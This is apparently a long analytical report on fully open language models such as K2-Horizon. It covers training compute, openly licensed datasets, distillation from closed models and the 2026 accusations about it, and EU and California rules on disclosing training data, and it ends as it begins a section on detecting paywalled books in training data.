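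The strongest model with public weights, training data and code at the end of 2026 appears to be the largest K2-Horizon model, from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi. When IFM announced it on September 3, its founder, Eric Xing, said the release should show that a model can be both open and competitive, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. At first IFM published only the largest model's final weights and promised the rest. By November its *K2-Horizon* report listed 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints saved during training, and 17 collections of code for the whole family.

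IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* compares the model with four open-weight and three closed ones. The table shows some of the results, in percent except in the first row. IFM took the other models' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could and ran the remaining tests itself.

| Test | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
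| GDPval, professional work (Elo rating) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,569 | 1,584 |
| Toolathlon, use of software tools | 65.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt, research-level physics | 8.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 16.9 |
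| AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy | 23 | 24 | 43 | 40 |

K2-Horizon comes closest to the closed models at using tools. On Toolathlon it beats GLM-5.2, which has twice as many weights, and narrowly beats the closed model GPT-5.6 Terra, which scores 64.8. It does much worse on hard science, but three of the four open-weight models in IFM's comparison score even lower on CritPt, between 3.1 and 5.4, so this weakness is not limited to fully open models. IFM spent 4.7 days on the model's reinforcement learning, and a longer run might have helped.

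Some of the shortfall in factual accuracy probably comes from size. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion weights, also scores 23, while Inkling, with 975 billion, scores 42 and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, scores 46. K2-Horizon's score may also understate its knowledge, because IFM trained it to decline questions it can't answer, whereas a model that guesses will sometimes be right by luck. Of the questions it doesn't get right, K2-Horizon declines to answer about 75%, while GPT-5.6 Luna declines only 7% and answers the rest incorrectly.

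IFM's comparison leaves out the strongest competitors. The *K2-Horizon* report says the model ranks first or second among five open models on most tests of coding and agentic work, but the five do not include Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which were both available before September. The closed models in the comparison were also not the best that OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* gives GDPval ratings from July of 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,668 for Kimi K3 and 1,514 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's rating differs by 16 points from the one IFM used, so the scale had moved slightly. Measured relative to GLM-5.2, K2-Horizon is about 211 points behind Kimi K3 and 303 behind Claude Fable 5.

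Elo ratings predict how often graders will prefer one model's work to another's. If two models are d points apart, the better one should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the comparisons. Graders would therefore prefer Kimi K3's work to K2-Horizon's about 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5's about 85% of the time. They would prefer GLM-5.2's only 58% of the time. The distance on Terminal-Bench is similar: K2-Horizon fails 30% of the tasks, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol fail between 11% and 12%.

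OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a GDPval rating of 1,494 in July, somewhat above K2-Horizon's. As a rough estimate, K2-Horizon was at least four months behind the closed models on this test when it came out. It was well ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, which had a rating of 1,190. Since September Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 and Moonshot has released K3.1 Pro, so K2-Horizon is further behind now. At the end of November Ai2 began another series of fully open releases, covering model training, research agents and models that handle images.

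### How much less compute the fully open models used

K2-Horizon reached these scores with far less compute than the closed models. It uses 23.6 billion weights per token and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training, which comes to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. The table's figure for Olmo 3 assumes a single pass through its 5.9-trillion-token dataset. The other estimates are from Epoch AI.

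| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (fully open) | November 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 times |
| K2-Horizon, largest (fully open) | September 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 times |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 times |
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 times |
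| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 27 times |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 200 times |

Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and it has none for the best closed models of 2026, which probably used more compute than GPT-5. Even so, K2-Horizon is far stronger than the original GPT-4 and used about a ninth of the compute, so public methods and data have become much more efficient since 2023.

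IFM could have trained a larger flagship with the chips it used. It made six models for devices ranging from phones to servers, and pretraining them all took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times what the largest model took. Half of the total went to a model that uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token. Another model, which uses only 4.7 billion weights per token, was trained on the same data with about a seventh of the compute and came within a few points of it. This model relies partly on a new technique, published by IFM, that lets each token use only a few of the many sets of weights in the attention mechanism. But a single model trained with the whole family's pretraining compute would still have had only about an eighth of GPT-5's.

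K2-Horizon trails GPT-5 partly because it used less compute. If both had used the same amount, the gap would have to come from data and techniques. As it is, the gap is closer to an upper limit on what private data and techniques are worth.

The release also includes guidance for building something larger. One of the costliest settings to get wrong is the peak learning rate, η. IFM found in small experiments that the best rate falls with the square root of N, the number of weights the model uses per token, not counting the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. With N in billions, η × √N lies between 0.00068 and 0.00086 for all six models. Someone planning a model that uses 100 billion weights per token could therefore start near

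0.00075 / √100 = 0.000075

without searching at full size. IFM has tried the rule only up to 32 billion weights per token, so the builder would still need to check it.

The published training logs also help other teams that use this recipe. Four of the models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss followed nearly the same curve once IFM divided it by each model's final loss. Another team can compare its run with that curve and may notice problems early. IFM chose its mixture of text by predicting how well each candidate mixture would do at full scale, because rankings from small tests can be misleading, as Microsoft AI also found.

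People disagree about whether data or compute is the bigger obstacle for open projects. argmin's *Public Intelligence* argues that data is the hard part, because enough capable people are available and a consortium of technology companies could pay for the chips with a tiny fraction of their funds. It suggests that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained models for under $10 million each, but such figures leave out experiments and failed runs. K2-Horizon weakens the argument about data, at least for pretraining, because other teams can now download a very large dataset that someone has already used successfully.

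However, about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, and the estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't include the compute used to generate them. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a generator that uses as many weights per token as K2-Horizon would need another 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth more. The synthetic text also contains some of what the generators learned in training, which may have included private data. K2-Horizon is therefore strong evidence of what a team can build from material that is public now, but weaker evidence of what it could build if no company had already trained a strong model.

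### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Even the training data of a fully open model may not be openly licensed. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) give the example of TxT360 in *The Common Pile v0.1*. TxT360 is an earlier version of one of the collections used to train K2-Horizon, and its open licence does not cover the web pages it contains. The researchers built a dataset of openly licensed text to find out whether such text is good enough to train on.

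The Common Pile holds about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, and leaves out anything whose licence forbids commercial use. The sources include court decisions, patents, open-access research, software, old books and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

The web was harder to use, because a Creative Commons notice on a page may apply only to a photograph. The researchers searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for such notices, checked the 1,000 sites with the most text by hand, and kept only those whose content was all suitably licensed. They also left out several large collections that might contain "licence laundering", where someone other than the owner attaches the licence.

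The two Comma models, each with 7 billion weights, were trained without unlicensed text, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as the 7-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which used similar amounts of compute but were trained on data that included unlicensed text. At this size, a developer does not need unlicensed text to match a good model from 2023. But Meta's models were two years old when Comma was trained, and developers had since become much better at selecting web pages for training.

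*open-sci-ref-0.02* compares the Common Pile with newer collections. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion weights on nine datasets, keeping the architecture, settings and number of tokens the same, and averaged their scores over 11 tests. Three of the datasets were permissively licensed. Models trained on the English part of one of these, Common Corpus, scored worst at every size. Those trained on the Common Pile's training mixture scored higher, but not as high as those trained on the best selections of ordinary web pages.

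The third permissive dataset, MixtureVitae, came close to FineWeb-Edu, a well-regarded selection of educational web pages, in the largest models, but almost entirely because of two tests. On MMLU, the MixtureVitae model scored 0.39 and the FineWeb-Edu model 0.26, where random guessing would score 0.25. On CommonsenseQA, they scored 0.49 and 0.21, where guessing would score 0.20. MixtureVitae contains a lot of instructions and worked reasoning that resemble such tests. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the licence alone does not predict how well a dataset will work, and that the mixture and filtering matter too.

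These results may not hold at the frontier. Training a model with 1.7 billion weights on 300 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-5. Most of the differences between datasets grew with model size, which suggests that weaker text might harm a large model more. MixtureVitae is evidence against this, since it ranked near the bottom in the smallest models and rose in the larger ones. The Comma models also lack the long post-training on practice tasks that makes a frontier model useful as an agent, so we can't learn anything about that stage from their match with Llama.

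The amount of text is a more definite problem. At roughly four bytes per token, the Common Pile holds about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, while K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 17 trillion and MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion. To train on 17 trillion tokens, a developer would have to go through the whole collection more than eight times or add synthetic text. MixtureVitae includes a large amount of synthetic text. Kandpal and colleagues avoided it because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. A generator trained only on openly licensed text would not have this problem, but a model at the level of Llama 2 would be a poor teacher for a frontier model.

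## Training a new model on a closed model's answers

In distillation, a competitor trains a new model on a closed model's answers. The new model can gain some of the closed model's abilities even if the developer keeps its training text, methods and weights private, and the competitor doesn't need to learn how the original was made. A company that lags only slightly behind the leading models may therefore have caught up partly by training on their answers.

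### How answers carry ability from one model to another

The builder collects questions that test the skills it wants, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems, and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher. The teacher returns answers, preferably with its working. The builder discards the bad answers and trains another model, the student, to predict the rest token by token, as in pretraining.

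Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The buyer sees only the token that the teacher happened to produce. But if the student gives the same three tokens probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average loss over many such answers is

−(0.7 ln q₁ + 0.2 ln q₂ + 0.1 ln q₃)

This is 0.89 if the student's probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, and it reaches its minimum of 0.80 when they equal the teacher's. Training therefore moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, even though the buyer never saw them. Epoch AI notes that in the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities, which gives it more information per token. A developer can always do this with its own models, but outsiders usually get only the text.

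Worked reasoning is much more useful to a student model than the final answer alone. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number of at most three digits, while the average math example in DeepSeek's training set for R1 has about 6,100 tokens, and the student can learn from every token. A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing practice tasks or grading the student's attempts.

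### What DeepSeek's students learned from R1

DeepSeek tested distillation with its own model as the teacher. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained six public models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the 800,000 examples it had also used for R1. An intermediate version of R1 had written most of the reasoning in those examples. The six models got no reinforcement learning. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

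| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
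| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

A model with 32 billion weights scored 25.6 points higher on AIME 2024 when trained to imitate R1 than when trained by reinforcement learning. Even a 14-billion-weight model trained to imitate R1 beat the larger reinforcement learning model on all four tests. Poor tuning probably does not explain the difference, since the ByteDance team's improved reinforcement learning method reached only 50 on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-weight model.

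DeepSeek's early experiments suggest a reason. When it tried reinforcement learning on two of its own smaller models, they repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores improved little. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good reasoning that a model already produces occasionally, whereas a teacher's solutions supply reasoning that the student would rarely have found alone.

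The training also required little compute or money. The examples average 5,355 tokens and total about 4.3 billion. Training a model with 32 billion weights on them for one pass takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Buying that much text at Moonshot's launch price for Kimi K3, $15 per million tokens, would cost about $65,000, plus the cost of any discarded answers. However, each student began as a model that Alibaba or Meta had already pretrained, so these figures cover only the last step.

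The experiment did not use a closed model, since R1's weights are public. Epoch AI writes that the students had access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples, which a customer of a closed model could also do. The greater difference is that DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning, while a customer sees only the reasoning the seller chooses to show.

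### How much compute distillation saves

A single test can exaggerate the benefit. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME 2024 but well below it on science and programming. Three-quarters of the training examples were about mathematics or programming, and a model that small can learn little else.

Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's students with ordinary Qwen models and found that how much compute distillation saved depended heavily on the test. To reach the same score, a student needed several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. For abilities in general, Epoch AI relies on two rougher comparisons. Olmo 3 used a sixth as many training tokens as Qwen 3, but distillation was only one part of the recipe that made this possible, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. The "mini" models that OpenAI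 distilled from its larger ones are probably several times smaller, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation might cut the compute a company needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence for this weak. One comparison measures a saving in tokens and the other a saving in weights, and neither translates directly into compute. OpenAI could also use its own models' full output probabilities, so an outsider with only text might save less. If a company needed four times less compute because of distillation and the leader had no such saving, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold.

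A student model mainly loses breadth. Mini models often do worse at recalling facts, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Developers may also choose training questions that resemble popular tests, and then the student's scores overstate how useful it is for other work.

Distillation is also weak on long tasks with computer tools. A recorded solution covers only the situations the teacher met, so a student that makes a mistake ends up in a situation the recording does not show. A student that departs from the recorded path in 1% of steps has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without departing from it. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, expects companies that distil to also need their own practice tasks and large-scale reinforcement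 learning.

### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of breaching its terms by training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs.

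The figures and skills in the first two columns below come from Anthropic. The last column is based on an assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange, a number Lambert suggested and Epoch AI used.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |
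| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use | 130 billion |

By this estimate, MiniMax collected about 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train R1's students, and DeepSeek collected about a third as much as it used for those students. Lambert thinks around 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The estimated totals would be much lower if most exchanges were short.

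Anthropic traced the requests to the companies with what it calls high confidence, but did not measure how much the answers improved their models. It still says that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, and it argues that their progress should not count as evidence that the controls have failed. These interests are a reason to treat its claim about the companies' advances more cautiously than its count of exchanges.

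On September 8, the US government's NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the companies that Anthropic had accused. In one of the advisory's most recent cases, Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

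The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large number of requests does not show how much a model gained from them.

Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Grok 4 came out that July and GPT-5 that August. DeepSeek could have used their answers to train later models, but not the original R1.

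The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. If that cost is the price of the answers, the omission is probably small, since a few billion tokens at Kimi K3's price would add about 1%. The omission is much larger if the cost includes what American developers spent to build models that could give such answers.

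China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and it accused Washington of double standards. The Global Times, a state newspaper, objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory gave no evidence.

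The ministry defended distillation as normal, which is different from denying that the six companies trained on American models' answers. The companies have said little. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Moonshot declined to comment.

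Both governments accept distillation as a generally legitimate technique, but they disagree about whether these companies were entitled to use it on American models. Reuters reports in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, published by NDTV, that distillation is not illegal, but that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

### How much of China's progress it explains

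Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and further trained a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These papers confirm that Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers, but they don't show that the developers needed those answers to build their models.

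A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Hindustan Times says limited access to chips has pushed companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to design models that use only some of their weights for each query.

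A developer could settle the question for a particular model by training it twice from the same pretrained weights, once with answers from American models and once without. No such comparison is public for Kimi K3 or its Chinese competitors.

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's answers. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This is good evidence that R1's method can improve reasoning without a reasoning model as teacher. But R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, so the result does not rule out that answers from American models helped R1 reach its much higher score.

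The release dates limit how much Claude Fable 5's answers could have contributed to Kimi K3. The US advisory says Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, but customers could first use Fable 5 in early June, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Hindustan Times reports that Fable was also unavailable worldwide for three weeks because the US government tried to restrict it to Americans. Training a new model takes months, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the final stages unless it had earlier access. It could have used answers from older models sooner.

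Some outsiders try to tell whether a model was trained on another model's answers by comparing the words and phrases that each uses unusually often. Epoch AI says such comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give them. Similar wording can also arise by accident. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic text, but it found that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

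By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's lag at release shrank by a month between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which came out in November. The lag should have grown if distillation were the main cause and American developers had stopped it after the September advisory. This is weak evidence against the US view, because Moonshot may have collected its data earlier and nobody has shown that the countermeasures worked.

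A student model can become better than its teacher if the builder can check the teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 60% of the time. If the builder asks for four solutions to each problem and keeps the correct ones, it will have a correct solution to about 97% of the problems, because the chance of four failures is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. A student trained on these solutions could become more reliable than the teacher at that kind of problem, and reinforcement learning could improve it further. The day the advisory came out, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China distils American models and "can never get ahead of us", which is true of a student that only imitates its teacher perfectly. Epoch AI expects distillation mainly to help followers catch up, but points out that a company that has caught up is in a better position to overtake.

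### Whether bought answers count as public information

Very many people can get a closed model's answers, but most of these answers require a login or payment, so they do not meet the usual standard for publicly accessible text. The seller's terms also restrict using them to train competing models, so they are not openly licensed for this purpose. The seller can stop selling access, show less of the model's reasoning, or change the answers it gives to customers it suspects of distillation, as the US advisory recommends. OpenAI could not restrict the GPT-3 paper in these ways after publishing it.

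The boundary is less clear in practice, because customers post answers on the public web and later models are trained on them, whether or not anyone intended it. If the teacher's weights are open, as R1's are, anyone with enough chips can run it and generate as many solutions as they like, and DeepSeek can't stop them.

A model trained on a closed model's answers is evidence that access to a frontier model helps others build similar models, but not that public documents would have been enough. Someone trying to build the first model at a new level of capability has no existing model at that level whose answers they can train on.

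Distillation also lets a builder copy a model's abilities without learning how to develop them. If Anthropic finds a better way to train Claude, a competitor can copy some of the improvement from Claude's new answers, but has to do so again after the next advance. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made a similar argument in April, saying that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American developers get better at detecting distillation.

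## Public and private text in the training data

A company that trains a model on Claude's answers benefits indirectly from the text that Anthropic used to train Claude. Someone who wants to build a comparable model without those answers needs to know how much of that text they could collect themselves. The EU and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Researchers have also tested models for signs that they were trained on particular paywalled books.

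### What developers must declare in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's AI Office can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

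Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For text, they tick one of three size bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They also state which kinds of source they used, such as public datasets, licensed text and users' conversations, and describe some of the material. The Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it requires more detail about public datasets and crawled websites than about licensed text, whose owners already know about their contracts.

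These answers are too coarse to show how one model's data differs from another's. Kieran Maynard, who collects the summaries, points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro is in the same size band as SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion weights. A developer that trained mostly on licensed text would tick the same box as one that used a single licensed collection. Nobody outside the company audits the answers before publication.

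In January 2025, the European AI Office presented an earlier draft, *Template for summary of training data*, which would have had developers report the total size of each kind of source. For example, if a company had reported 12 trillion tokens from public datasets, 6 trillion from its own crawling, 2 trillion of licensed text and 1 trillion from other private datasets, anyone could have calculated that 3 of its 21 trillion tokens, or 14%, were private. AI companies had told the office in a consultation that they opposed disclosing precise composition or percentages. The final form drops the separate sizes, and the Commission confirms in its notice that developers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources".

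### The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

The table gives the main answers from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Kind of source | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Yes, including Common Crawl | Yes, including Common Crawl and datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
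| Data licensed from rights holders | "Other": partnerships that may include archives and metadata | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Yes, unnamed | Yes, unnamed |
| Pages from the company's own crawler | Yes, from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Yes, from March 2024 to July 2026 |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, unless users opt out | Yes, from users who allow it or send feedback |
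| Synthetic data | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models | Yes, partly from unreleased Anthropic models |
| Anything else | Material created by OpenAI, its vendors and professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

Developers must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public datasets for that type of content. OpenAI names only Common Crawl, for text. If its answer is complete, every other public text dataset it used was below that threshold. But OpenAI also used public image datasets and names none of them. It would have needed at least 34 for all of them to be below 3%, so it may have left some out. Neither company states which of Common Crawl's many snapshots it used, so an outsider cannot assemble the same pages.

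The Commission's form has only "yes" and "no" boxes for licensed data, but OpenAI added a third, "other". OpenAI explains that its partnerships may give it access to non-public content, and that it does not seek them solely to get publicly available data. It therefore seems to think some private text is worth negotiating for, but the summary does not show how much OpenAI got or what difference that text made.

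For crawled pages, the form requires a list of the top 10% of all domains by the amount of content they supplied. Neither company names any domains, but both mention types of source. OpenAI mentions academic and patent repositories, legal and government sites, document-sharing services and community sites. Anthropic mentions technical documentation, open-source software, reference works and mathematics sites. The Commission's notice describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", which may be how companies justify leaving out the names.

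OpenAI says it began crawling in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but in its California disclosure it says it began collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may cover pages that someone else had saved.

A rebuilder could replace some of the private material much more easily than the rest. Anyone can buy printed books and scan them, which is presumably what Anthropic means by "acquired physical texts". The owner of a news archive can license it to several companies, so a rebuilder with enough money could often license the same text. Users' conversations are harder to replace, because a company needs a popular product to collect them. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions of its models, and no competitor can get that.

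Synthetic text is harder to classify as public or private. A rebuilder can generate some with an open-weight model, but OpenAI used GPT-5.6, which is stronger than most open-weight models. The private text used to train GPT-5.6 may also have influenced the training text it generated for GPT-6 Astra. Even if OpenAI had published the share of text from each kind of source, the private share would not have included this indirect contribution.

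### How well developers comply

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin search for the summaries and grade them. As of January 12, 2026, they knew of only five (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In March, the same researchers wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the leading developers had still published none.

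The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and 20 models that seemed to need one but had none. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and 46 missing, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol and several Gemini models. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, partly because one summary can legally cover several closely related models.

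| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades combine answers to 242 questions, such as whether the summary is easy to find, complete and clear enough for a copyright holder to act on. They measure how well a developer filled in the form. To get an A for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would probably have had to list the websites it crawled, which no developer had done by August, but it would not have had to reveal its mix of public and private text.

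In late August the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Even if all of them comply, outsiders will still learn only which kinds of source the companies used, not in what proportions.

### California's disclosures

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, lists the 12 required items, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed any of the datasets, and whether it used synthetic data. Developers can give the number of data points as a broad range and don't have to break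 it down by source.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems. It describes the datasets as containing "trillions of tokens" from public sources, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic data. Goodwin found Anthropic's version more detailed and better organised, but neither company names a dataset.

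Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had relied on generalisations and hypothetical examples rather than specific evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). By July the dispute had reached a federal appeals court. If true, xAI's claim would matter a great deal to a rebuilder, but the company had an obvious interest in making it.

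None of these European and Californian disclosures gives the private share of the text used to train GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The summaries would look the same whether that share was 1% or 50%. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026), by contrast, volunteers that it trained Apertus 1.5 on 17 trillion tokens, all from public datasets. This was easy to disclose because the initiative had no private text to protect.

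### Testing models for paywalled books

Outsiders can sometimes detect whether a model trained on a particular text, even if its developer won't say. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested this on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of computing books. O'Reilly lets anyone read the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four. Readers have to pay for the rest, so the researchers could test free and paywalled text from the same books.

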